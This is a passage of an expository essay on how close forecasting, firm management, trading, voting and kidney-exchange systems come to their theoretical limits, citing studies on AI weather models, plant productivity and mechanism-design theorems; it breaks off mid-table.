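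More realistic simulations support Lorenz's mechanism. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how tiny errors first grow around thunderstorms, where they make the predicted clouds completely wrong within 6 to 12 hours. The errors then spread outwards and reach planetary scale after about two weeks. This process matters little in today's forecasts because their starting errors are too large. It would become the main obstacle only if those errors fell to about a tenth of their present size.

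### A day gained every decade

Forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, according to Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015). A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) reports that one-week forecasts had become about as good as three-day forecasts were in 1980.

This progress required a great deal of calculation. In 1922 the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a six-hour forecast that had taken him about six weeks to work out by hand. It predicted a change in pressure that was far too large. Decades later, Peter Lynch showed that Richardson's method gives a reasonable answer if one first smooths the starting data. Richardson had most of the right equations, but he lacked a computer and a good way to prepare the measurements.

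Satellites supplied many of the missing measurements. In the early 1980s, forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and had few weather stations, were much worse than those for the Northern Hemisphere. The gap had almost closed by about 2000. Satellites measure radiation rather than wind or temperature at a given height, so weather services also had to develop data assimilation, which combines a recent forecast with new observations. One version searches for the starting state whose forecast best fits all the observations over several hours.

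Countries also had to share their data, since next week's weather in Europe depends on today's weather over the Pacific. The World Weather Watch, which the World Meteorological Organization set up in 1963, organised this exchange. European countries founded the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in 1975 and pooled money for computers that few of them could have afforded alone.

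It's hard to say how much each of these contributed, because each made the others more useful. But almost all of the gain came from technology and organisation, since human brains did not change between 1980 and 2020 and no plausible improvement in recruiting or training forecasters could have turned a three-day forecast into a seven-day one. The weather services of 1980 were far below the task limit, even though their best forecasters may have been close to the biological limit at reading a weather map.

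### How many days are left

In *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (2019), Zhang, Emanuel and colleagues used two modern global models to estimate how much further forecasts could improve. They measured how quickly forecasts that began from almost the same state diverged. Penn State, where Zhang worked, reported that useful forecasts in the middle latitudes then reached nine or ten days, that another four or five days were possible, and that the limit was about two weeks. If forecasts gained one day per decade, they would reach that limit around 2070.

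The extra five days are a best case. Zhang's group explained in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020), after two other meteorologists had questioned the method, that the gain requires a nearly perfect model and starting errors reduced to 10 per cent of their current size. That reduction is about 3.3 halvings, so each halving would add about a day and a half. If Lorenz was right, reducing the errors further would add much less.

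Other simulations give somewhat later limits. Falko Judt used a model detailed enough to represent large storms and put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher found some skill up to about 23 days in ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states. Averaging an ensemble removes the details on which its members disagree, so the average stays skillful longer than a single forecast.

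### Thirty days, in hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the two-week limit using GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, to predict the weather six hours ahead. It makes longer forecasts by using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

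Vonich and Hakim ran forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, calculated how a small change in each starting value would have reduced the error, and adjusted the values accordingly. They repeated this many times, fitting the first two days of weather and then progressively longer periods. The final adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere, so the new starting states were not obviously unrealistic.

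The adjustments reduced the average squared error on day ten by 86 per cent, making the typical error about 63 per cent smaller. All 732 forecasts improved by at least 77 per cent. For 61 of them, Vonich and Hakim fitted up to 32 days of weather. In those forecasts, the error on day 15 was about as large as an ordinary GraphCast forecast's on day 5, and the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days.

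No one could have made these forecasts in advance, because the method requires data on the weather it is predicting. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting states exist. They argue that if one of them leads to an accurate 30-day forecast of the real atmosphere, the atmosphere must be predictable at least that far ahead on large scales.

That doesn't necessarily follow, because GraphCast's starting state has millions of adjustable values, and the search could have found values that happen to produce the right weather without being closer to the real starting conditions. Similarly, if a program turned any number into a sequence of coin tosses, you could probably find one among a few million numbers that reproduces the last 20 real tosses, but it wouldn't help you predict the next one.

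Vonich and Hakim have some good replies. A starting state contains only 1.6 per cent as many values as the 32 days of weather it has to reproduce. On average, the adjustments also strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which other measurements suggest is too weak in ERA5. Forecasts fitted to only 14 days of weather stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30. Some of this advantage is to be expected, because a forecast that is accurate on day 14 resembles a new forecast starting that day, and should stay useful for another week or more.

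The adjusted states also helped much less in a different AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. On day four they reduced its squared error by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather can't use all of the adjusted values, which explains part of the difference. The rest of the difference suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Voosen (2025), in *30-day forecast?*, reports that other experts also doubted that the adjusted states matched the real atmosphere.

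### The same gain from a different correction

Vonich and Hakim published stronger evidence for this objection in November 2026. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, they adjusted GraphCast itself and left the starting state alone. They fitted ten-day forecasts from 36 dates in 2017.

| What they adjusted | Reduction in squared error over ten days |
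|---|---|
| Starting state only | 79% |
| GraphCast only | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| GraphCast only, with a new adjustment each day | 87% |

Even adjusting only 1,536 values, about 0.004 per cent of GraphCast's total, reduced the error on day ten by 71 per cent. If changing the model works as well as changing the starting state, a good fit can't show that the error came from the starting state. The two researchers now say the new results raise "uncertainty" about their earlier interpretation, and they ask where meaningful improvement ends and overfitting begins.

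They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast as well as GraphCast's. The accepted changes reduced the typical error by 31 per cent in GraphCast and 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather. If each halving of the error extends the forecast by a day and a half, a 21 per cent reduction extends it by about half a day. Even that may be too high, because the two models learned from the same data and may share mistakes. The 30-day result therefore makes the two-week estimate less secure but is far from refuting it.

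### AI forecasts and the missing butterfly

In ordinary use, without hindsight, AI models now match or beat the best physics-based models on many standard scores. Selz and Craig note that Pangu-Weather was the first AI model to slightly outperform ECMWF's physics-based model. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models outperform the best physics-based models on a wide range of common measures and need far less computing. ECMWF has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025.

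*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) lists some important exceptions. AI models can do worse on record-breaking extremes, which are missing from their training data. They predict the paths of tropical cyclones fairly well but their strength poorly. They still depend on physics-based models for their training data and usually for their starting states. Their success is partly due to the institutions they compete with, which spent decades collecting and reconciling the observations.

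AI models have not clearly extended how far ahead daily weather can be forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts remain useful for 9.3 days, about as long as the physics-based forecasts of 2019. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, say AI models do very well up to two weeks ahead and get worse after that. Their system matches ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at longer range and beats it on several measures in weeks five and six. It predicts only slow changes in the atmosphere, not the weather on a particular day, so this doesn't contradict Lorenz.

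The AI models are poor evidence of how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Selz and Craig reduced the usual starting errors to a thousandth of their size and ran forecasts with six AI models. None reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors, known as the butterfly effect, in a physically realistic way. In some models the errors grew quickly, but only because of numerical noise, and in some cases this growth disappeared on a different type of processor. An AI model could therefore make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

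Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that omit small, fast motions. That omission may also be why the forecasts are so good, since a model can learn the average effect of small motions without following every error in them. When they ran a version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward one hour at a time instead of 24, errors grew more realistically but the forecasts were useful for only two days. Part of that drop may simply be because the hourly version makes 24 times as many predictions, each of which adds its own error. However, they found the same trade-off in a much simpler system whose equations they knew exactly.

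An earlier theoretical limit on weather forecasting turned out to be misleading. Researchers once estimated that forecasting from past records alone would take about 10<sup>30</sup> years of data, but AI models do it with about 40 years. The researchers had assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and predict that the same weather would follow. Their estimate may well have been right for that method, but it didn't limit forecasting by other methods, such as neural networks, which learn general patterns and can apply what happened in one region to another.

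Lorenz's limit is harder to escape, because it comes from the atmosphere and would apply to any forecaster. But where it lies depends on how strongly small motions affect large ones, which researchers have estimated mostly from simulations. Vonich and Hakim think the effect may be weaker than most meteorologists believe. To show that, someone would have to issue forecasts three or four weeks ahead that predict the weather on individual days consistently enough to rule out luck.

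## Firms: how much management and competition leave undone

Weather services check every forecast against the actual weather and share their data, so they soon learn when another service has a better method. Firms learn much less about how they compare. A factory owner may never see inside a rival's factory, and profits depend on prices and luck as well as management. But a badly run firm can lose its customers and close, a pressure that weather services mostly escape. If that pressure is strong enough, surviving firms should be close to the best known practice.

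### Survival of the profitable

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition can select good methods even if no owner understands them. He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. The travellers who get far will all be on that road, though none of them planned it. In the same way, firms that happen to use profitable methods survive, and others copy them. In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that economists can assume firms maximise profit, because firms that happen to act as if they were doing so will prosper and expand, while the rest will tend to lose resources.

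If Friedman is right, nearly all firms in a competitive industry should be well run. Alchian's version implies less, because a firm needs only some profit to survive, not the maximum. A mediocre firm can last for decades if its rivals are mediocre too.

Selection can also be slow. If well-run firms produce half of an industry's output and grow 5 per cent a year faster than the others, they will take about 45 years to reach 90 per cent. In that time many good managers will retire, and new firms will enter, some of them badly run.

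### Twice the output from the same inputs

Economists test the selection argument by comparing total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much a firm produces from given amounts of capital, labour and materials. The usual formula is

TFP = Y / (K<sup>a</sup> × L<sup>b</sup> × M<sup>c</sup>),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and M is materials. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If b is 0.3, for example, 10 per cent more labour raises output by about 3 per cent.

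*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in the average US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. These industries are narrowly defined, such as saw-blade manufacturing. The ratio is about 2.3 in an industry where it is one standard deviation above the average, and 1.6 where it is one below. In China and India, the ratio averages more than 5.

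More productive plants are more likely to survive in almost every country and industry that economists have studied, but this selection leaves large productivity differences in place. From one year to the next, plants typically keep 60 to 80 per cent of their productivity lead or deficit, measured in logarithms. At that rate, half of a lead would disappear within one and a half to three years. But temporary errors in the data make leads seem to shrink faster than they do, so the real differences probably last longer.

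### Good plants that stay small

Competition can also raise productivity by moving workers and capital from less productive plants to more productive ones. Suppose a plant's output equals its productivity times the square root of the number of workers, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Two plants, with productivities of 2 and 1, share 100 workers. If the less productive plant employs 80 of them, total output is 17.9. If the more productive plant employs 80, total output is 22.4, or 25 per cent more, although neither plant has improved. No other split produces more, because at this point an extra worker would add the same amount at either plant.

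Hsieh and Klenow (2009), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, applied this idea to data on individual plants. An extra unit of labour or capital would have added far more output in some plants than in others, and these gaps were wider in China and India than in the United States. They calculated that narrowing the gaps to the US level would raise manufacturing TFP by 30 to 50 per cent in China and 40 to 60 per cent in India. Cheap credit for state-owned firms may explain some of the misallocation in China, and limits on firm size may explain some of it in India.

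US manufacturing was about 2.3 times as productive as China's in 1998. Better allocation would have multiplied China's TFP by 1.5, reducing the ratio to about 1.5. Klenow (2022) therefore attributes roughly half of the gap with China, and about a third of the gap with India, to misallocation. The rest comes from the plants themselves or their surroundings, such as an unreliable power supply.

The US level is not an upper limit either. By Hsieh and Klenow's measure, US manufacturing would have been 43 per cent more productive in 1997 if labour and capital had been ideally allocated.

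### How much of the spread is real

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured inputs don't explain, so mistakes in the data look like differences in productivity. If a warehouse is missing from a plant's recorded assets, the plant will seem more efficient than it is. If such mistakes are common, firms could be much closer to best practice than they appear.

Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2021), in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, found a way to estimate the effect of these errors. Suppose a plant has real sales of 100 but reports 50 too much every year. If it expands by a tenth, its real sales rise to 110 and its reported sales rise from 150 to 160, an increase of less than 7 per cent. A plant that really sold 150 would report growth of 10 per cent after the same expansion. If plants with unusually high sales for their inputs also report unusually little growth when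 they add inputs, some of the high sales are probably errors.

Correcting for this reduced the potential gain from reallocation by 20 per cent in India and by 60 per cent in the United States. The objection is therefore strong for the US figures but much weaker for India's. It could even widen the contrast between the two countries. Hsieh and Klenow calculated that ideal allocation would raise TFP by 43 per cent in the United States and by about 128 per cent in India in 1994. After the corrections, those gains would be about 17 and 102 per cent, and matching US efficiency would raise India's TFP by just over 70 per cent instead of about 60. (This is only a rough calculation, because the two studies cover different years.)

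Differences in data editing may also exaggerate that contrast. The US Census Bureau edits doubtful answers and fills in missing ones before most economists see them. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, examined the plants' original answers and found much more variation. Even after they removed extreme values, measured efficiency of allocation was about five times as high in the cleaned data as in the raw data for 2002 and 2007, and 50 times as high for 2012. American factories are unlikely to waste that much, so the raw answers probably contain some very large errors. If India's statisticians clean their data less thoroughly, part of India's apparent misallocation comes from the difference in editing.

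Researchers usually know a plant's sales but not how many units it sold, so a plant that charges more because it has no nearby rival looks more efficient than it is. But efficient producers tend to charge less, so sales understate the real differences between plants. Economists have found larger differences when they counted physical output.

Even an accurately measured gap isn't always waste. An interview published by the Stone Centre, an economics research centre, about work by Bils and colleagues mentions unavoidable costs of transport and of adjusting to change. If moving a machine costs more than the machine would add elsewhere, it should stay where it is.

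Recent research on accounting suggests that bad measurement and bad management often go together. Private American firms aren't required to have their accounts audited, so the quality of their records varies widely. *Financial Reporting Practices and Firm Productivity* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that record quality explains as much of the variation in productivity as management practices do. Part of the effect comes from more accurate measurement, but good records also give managers better information.

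### Twenty cotton mills near Mumbai

An experiment can avoid many of these problems, because random assignment should make data errors about equally common in both groups. Between 2008 and 2011 the economist Nicholas Bloom, who co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, and four colleagues ran one in Indian firms that wove cotton cloth. They approached 66 firms near Mumbai, and 17 agreed to take part. Consultants from an international firm spent a month examining each of 20 plants. The researchers had picked 11 of the firms at random, and in 14 plants belonging to those firms the consultants stayed another four months to help introduce 38 management practices. The six control plants received only the month's examination.

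Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India* describes dirty, disorganised factories where 19 per cent of the workforce did nothing but check and mend cloth. The new practices would have been ordinary in a good factory elsewhere. Staff recorded every defect and met daily to discuss the causes. They serviced looms before they broke down, labelled and counted the yarn in the storeroom, and wrote down standard procedures. Managers also began to reward workers who performed well.

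*Does Management Matter?* (2013) reported that productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. The plants made fewer defective pieces of cloth and kept less yarn in stock, and within three years the treated firms had opened more plants. The researchers estimated that the changes added about $300,000 a year to each plant's profits. The consultants would normally have charged about $250,000, so the advice would have paid for itself within a year.

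Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a comparison between well-run and badly run firms, which may differ in many other ways. The main weakness is the small sample, which leaves a wide margin of error around the 17 per cent. The firms that agreed to take part may also have been those with the most to gain or those most willing to change.

A gain of 17 per cent is also small compared with the productivity differences between plants. On a log scale, it is about a quarter of the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles in the average US industry, and only a tenth of the gap in India if a plant at the 90th percentile there is five times as productive as one at the 10th. Five months of advice couldn't replace old looms or teach the workers to read, and some of the gap is measurement error. The experiment shows that owners had missed a profitable improvement, but it doesn't show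 that bad management explains most of the gap.

### Why the owners had not done it already

Lack of knowledge was the main reason. Many owners had never heard of practices such as inventory targets and standard operating procedures, or didn't realise how much they could help, according to NBER's *Does Management Matter?*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper. Others thought their quality was fine because it was no worse than that of other local mills. Go professionals before AlphaGo made a similar mistake when they judged their moves by the standards of other professionals. (This differs from cases in which people know of a better rule but have no incentive to adopt it.)

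Competition hadn't corrected the mistake, because well-run firms found it hard to expand. Owners rarely trusted anyone outside the family to run a plant, so the number of male relatives predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did. Tariffs also kept out foreign cloth. Alchian's argument depends on better firms growing or others copying them, and neither happened much in this industry.

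Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment began (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The original treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used many more than the control plants. Firms had often introduced the practices in their other plants, but hardly any had spread to rival firms.

The most common explanations for abandoning a practice were that a manager had left or that the directors were short of time, which suggests that many mills lost useful practices by accident. A firm can therefore fall below a standard it has already reached, as average test scores did in Norway. Some of the abandoned practices may not have been worth the trouble, however, in which case the mills had been closer to their best practice than the consultants thought.

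### Rivals, eldest sons and hired managers

The World Management Survey measures whether firms elsewhere have similar problems. Interviewers telephone plant managers and ask open questions about how they monitor production, set targets, and promote or dismiss staff, then score each of 18 practices from 1 to 5. The interviewers don't tell the managers about the scores and know nothing about the firm's financial results. Scur, Sadun and colleagues explain in *The World Management Survey at 18* (2021) that the survey is meant to measure how an organisation works, not just how talented its managers are.

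In *Management as a technology?*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen used data from more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries. The United States had the highest average management score, weighted by firm size, but it was only about 3.3 out of 5, so even there many firms lacked basic practices. Managers seldom know this about their own firms. When interviewers ask them to rate their firm's management, most say it is above average, and their ratings have little to do with how well the firm performs.

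The World Management Survey's *Original Papers* report large differences between firms in the same country, with a long tail of extremely badly managed ones. They also report that poor management is more common where competition is weak and where a family passes control to the eldest son. Both associations fit the selection argument, since a firm can survive longer with bad methods if it has few rivals or if its owner values family control above profit.

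Family ownership by itself doesn't seem to be the problem. In *All in the family*, Scur finds that family-owned firms with an outside chief executive are managed about as well as other firms, while those with a family member in charge are managed worse. To test whether this link is causal, the study uses the make-up of the chief executive's family, since having a suitable heir depends partly on chance. This method more than doubled the estimated harm from having a family member in charge. That should rule out the possibility that families just hold on to firms that were already struggling, provided the children affect management only through the succession.

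One likely reason, which Gatti and Islam (2024) mention in *Dysfunctional Family Management*, is that families choose from a small talent pool. If managerial ability follows a bell curve, the best of three children should be about 0.85 SD above average, and the best of 1,000 candidates about 3.2 SD. A family that always chooses the eldest son loses even the 0.85 SD advantage. The real difference between the two pools is smaller, because children of successful founders may be more able than average and no firm can identify the best candidate perfectly.

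Good practices also fail to spread within a single company. In *What Drives Differences in Management?*, Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017) surveyed 32,000 US manufacturing plants and found that 40 per cent of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm. These plants have the same owners and could share what they know, so ignorance of what rivals do can't explain that part of the variation. Some of it may be sensible adaptation to different products or workforces.

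Management accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity among those plants, about as much as research and development and twice as much as information technology. A 2014 review by Bloom and Lemos put management's share at about a quarter, both within and between countries. *Management and Firm Dynamism* (2025), by Schuh, Bloom and colleagues, attributes to management about a fifth of the productivity differences between the United States and other countries. All of these figures depend on how well a short set of questions measures good management, so the true share could be larger.

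The 2025 paper also finds that well-managed firms open, close, buy and sell plants more often and improve the plants they buy, which helps better management spread. In the paper's model, a ban on mergers and acquisitions would reduce GDP by about 15 per cent, and stronger competition would help mainly by shifting business away from badly managed plants. Both results are simulated, and nobody has observed an economy with such a ban.

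*The Role of Management Practices in Productivity* (2025) found that firms with a 10 per cent higher management score had 5.2 per cent higher labour productivity, and that the link was weaker in family-owned firms. This is only a correlation, and it may partly reflect that productive firms can afford better managers.

Competition can also force existing firms to improve. James Schmitz studied iron-ore mines in the United States and Canada, whose output per hour had hardly changed for years. In the early 1980s, cheap Brazilian ore began to threaten their sales in the Midwest, and within a few years output per hour had doubled. Much of the gain came from relaxing rules about which workers could do which jobs. Before the Brazilian ore arrived, an observer could easily have mistaken the mines' flat productivity for the most they could achieve.

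### The best firm and the best possible firm

All these studies compare firms with other firms. If total factor productivity is distributed symmetrically within an industry, raising a typical US plant to the 90th percentile would increase its output by nearly 40 per cent with the same inputs. Some of that gap is measurement error, and some reflects better machines or locations that not every plant could have. But the gap would be the same whether plants at the 90th percentile had already reached the task limit or could still double their output.

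The distance also depends on which firms are compared. In the 1980s James Womack and colleagues found that a General Motors plant in Massachusetts needed 31 hours of labour to assemble a car, while Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan needed 16. A study of American plants alone would have missed most of this difference. In 1984 General Motors and Toyota reopened a failed General Motors plant in California under Toyota's management and rehired many of its former workers. The reopened plant needed 19 hours per car. The workers could therefore do far better than they had under the old system, but Toyota's 16 hours was the best at the time rather than a limit.

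The current best has kept improving since then. In 2016 Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal reported that labour productivity among the world's leading manufacturers rose by 2.8 per cent a year between 2001 and 2013, compared with 0.6 per cent among other firms. At that rate the leaders became about 39 per cent more productive in 12 years, so the leaders of 2001 were well below the task limit, at least with the technology that followed. The figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the researchers reselected the leading group each year and some firms enter it through luck or high prices.

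Physics limits how much firms can get from particular inputs. The best gas-fired power stations turn about 64 per cent of the energy in their fuel into electricity. If the gas burns at around 1,600°C, thermodynamics allows at most about 84 per cent, which leaves room for a gain of at most about 20 percentage points in that process. Economists have no similar formula for how well people could organise a factory, and a firm can also change what it makes.

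## Markets, votes and organ exchanges: limits proved by theorem

Economists have proved limits on what is possible in trading and voting, but not in management. Each proof covers every possible rule of a certain kind, including rules nobody has invented yet, so it sets a task limit. Researchers can use these proofs to separate losses that no reform could prevent from those that a better rule could.

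### A buyer and a seller with private values

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a seller with one object and one possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. In the simplest example, each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

If the buyer and seller traded whenever the buyer's value was higher, they would trade half the time. The buyer's value would exceed the seller's by 1/3 on average in those cases, so the average gain over all cases would be 1/6. Honest traders could achieve this by writing down their values and trading at the midpoint of the two numbers whenever the buyer's is higher.

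But honesty doesn't pay. Suppose the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and the buyer is honest. A seller who writes 0.4 gains 0.09 on average, while one who writes 0.6 gains 0.12, because the better price more than makes up for the lost sales. Buyers have the same reason to write down too little. Once both sides have adjusted to each other, a seller with value s and a buyer with value b write

seller: (2/3)s + 1/4  
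buyer: (2/3)b + 1/12.

A seller with a value of 0.4 now asks for about 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have made both better off.

With these strategies, trade happens only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. The chance of that is 9/32, and the average gap in those cases is 1/2, so the average gain is 9/64, about 84 per cent of what it would be if every beneficial trade happened. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rule can do better in this example if taking part is voluntary and no outsider adds money. They also worked out what a profit-seeking broker would do if all trade had to go through him.

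| Rule | Least gap at which they trade | Chance of trade | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect trade | 0 | 50% | 0.167 |
| Best voluntary rule without subsidy | 1/4 | 28% | 0.141 |
| Broker who maximises his profit | 1/2 | 12.5% | 0.083 (half goes to the broker) |

The best voluntary rule misses 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades but loses only 16 per cent of the total gain, because the trades it misses would have produced only small gains.

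The buyer and seller would have no reason to lie about their values if the buyer paid the seller's stated value and the seller received the buyer's. Neither could get a better price by lying, because each person's stated value would affect only whether they traded. But if the values were 0.4 and 0.6, the buyer would pay 0.4 and the seller would receive 0.6, so someone else would have to supply the missing 0.2. The average subsidy would be 1/6, as much as the entire gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy is enough.

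Greater intelligence would not help the traders, because the calculation already assumes that both choose the best possible strategy. Less calculating people may do better. In experiments by Valley and colleagues in 2002, people who could talk to each other gained more from trading than the theorem allows for purely self-interested traders.

The result also depends on there being only two traders. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites several proofs that trade approaches perfect efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, because each person then has less influence on the price. The result also depends on uncertainty about whether there is anything to gain from trade. If every buyer valued the object more than any seller did, a fixed price between the two groups' valuations would always lead to an efficient trade.

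### What no voting rule can do

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on combining people's preferences. Suppose voters rank three or more options, and a rule turns their rankings into a single ranking for the group. Arrow showed that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking whatever the voters prefer.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
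- The group's order of A and B depends only on how the voters order those two.
- No single voter always decides the result.

Majority voting fails the first condition because the group's preferences can form a cycle. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

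Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related result in the 1970s. Any rule that picks one winner from three or more possible winners, without using chance, either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards a voter for misstating their preferences. For example, suppose 100 people vote for one candidate each:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
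| 45 | A | B | C |
| 40 | B | A | C |
| 15 | C | B | A |

If everyone votes honestly, A wins with 45 votes. But the 15 supporters of C prefer B to A, and if they vote for B, B wins by 55 to 45.

These theorems leave room for good voting rules in some cases, though people often think they rule them out entirely. With only two options, majority voting satisfies Arrow's conditions and gives nobody a reason to lie. It also works with many options if they lie along a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite. Suppose five voters want tax rates of 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, and the rule picks the middle one, 20. If the voter who wants 30 claims to want 90, the result is still 20.

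Letting one randomly drawn ballot decide the result also removes the reason to lie, though it may choose an option that almost everyone dislikes. Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, so it doesn't apply if voters score each option. But scoring doesn't prevent dishonest voting, because Gibbard's proof covers ballots of any kind.

The theorems also don't measure how far existing elections are from the best possible, only that every rule sometimes fails. In the example with 100 voters, B would beat A by 55 to 45 and C by 85 to 15 in two-way contests. A rule that elects any candidate who wins every two-way contest would choose B even if everyone voted honestly, though it could fail in other elections.

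### Bargaining over used cars

Real trade is easier to compare with theory. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 negotiations at American wholesale auctions where dealers buy used cars. The auction house first takes bids. If the highest bid is below the seller's secret minimum price, the seller and the highest bidder can exchange offers until they agree or one gives up.

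Nobody observes what a car is worth to a dealer, so Larsen had to infer it. He estimated buyers' values from the auction prices and sellers' values from their responses to the first offer. A seller who accepts $7,000 presumably values the car at no more than that, and one who walks away presumably values it at no less. These responses give only a range for sellers' values, so his results are ranges too.

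Private information cost very little. Under the best rule that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem allows, buyers and sellers would together lose $9 to $59 per negotiation compared with perfect trade. That is at most about 2.4 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 16 per cent in the simple example. Most car sellers valued their cars much less than the buyers did, so the two sides were rarely unsure whether a deal was worthwhile.

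Actual bargaining did much worse, and nearly all of the loss was avoidable in theory. When the seller was a dealer, the loss was $422 to $1,139 per negotiation, or 17 to 23 per cent of the possible gain. When the seller was a large company such as a rental firm, the loss was 12 to 20 per cent. About 35 per cent of negotiations failed, and in roughly half or more of those the buyer valued the car more than the seller did.

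It is less clear that it was avoidable in practice. The best theoretical rule requires everyone to know how buyers' and sellers' values are distributed and to trust that honesty is in their interest, while haggling requires neither. Larsen mentions a hypothesis that haggling survives because it works reasonably well in many settings, even if it is not the best method in any of them.

A simpler change might still recover much of the loss. If the seller made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the average total gain would be between $2,344 and $4,999, compared with $1,993 to $3,933 now. But the buyer's share would fall from more than $800 to between $474 and $649. An auction house that adopted this rule could lose buyers to competitors, which is a good reason not to adopt it even if it makes the whole market more efficient.

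A mediator's skill also affects whether a deal closes. In many negotiations over used cars, an employee of a third company passes offers between the two sides by phone. Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, found that the best mediators were 22 per cent more likely to close a deal than the weakest, mainly because they helped the two sides agree faster. Better mediation could therefore save some of the lost deals without changing the rules.

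### Swapping kidneys

Many people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but can't, because their blood types don't match or the patient's immune system would attack the organ. Almost every country forbids buying a kidney. But two of these patients may be able to swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other patient.

Doctors had suggested kidney swaps in the 1980s but arranged very few. In 2004 the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver adapted a method that game theorists had devised for trading houses without money. Each owner picks the house they like best, which may be their own. If you start with any owner and keep moving to the owner of the house they picked, you eventually go round in a loop. The owners in the loop take the houses they picked and leave, and the rest repeat the process with the remaining houses. Nobody can get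 a better house by lying about their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because it allows voters to rank the overall results in any order, whereas these owners care only about which house they get.

In a kidney exchange, a donor whose partner has already received a kidney might back out, so surgeons perform all the operations in a swap at the same time. A swap between two pairs requires four operations and a swap among three requires six, which is about the most that hospitals can manage at once. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver therefore worked out how to arrange as many transplants as possible using small swaps, and helped surgeons in New England set up an exchange.

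A chain of kidney donations avoids the need for simultaneous surgery. It starts with someone who gives a kidney to a stranger and asks for nothing in return. The recipient's partner then gives to another patient, and so on. If someone breaks their promise, the chain stops, but no pair has given a kidney without receiving one. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) reports that chains came to account for about 90 per cent of transplants on the National Kidney Registry, the largest American platform.

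### Hundreds of missing transplants

By 2014 kidney exchange was producing about 800 transplants a year in the United States. But 62 per cent took place within a single hospital and outside the three national platforms, which wastes useful donors. People with type O blood can donate to patients of any blood type but can receive only from type O donors. Exchanges within hospitals gave 22.8 per cent of type O kidneys to patients with other blood types, compared with 6.5 per cent on the National Kidney Registry.

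Suppose a hospital has two pairs, each with a type A patient and a type O donor who don't match for immune reasons. It can swap the donors and be sure of two transplants. If it enters both pairs on the national platform instead, each patient has about an 80 per cent chance of a transplant, so the hospital expects only 1.6 transplants. But in a simple model by Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, entering the two pairs would allow four transplants across the country, because each type O donor could help a type O patient whose own donor is type A. A more realistic estimate by Agarwal and colleagues is just under three. A hospital that does its best for its own patients can therefore reduce the total number of transplants.

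Size matters too, because a larger pool contains more possible matches. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how many transplants exchanges of different sizes would produce for each donor:

| Exchange | Transplants per donor |
|---|---|
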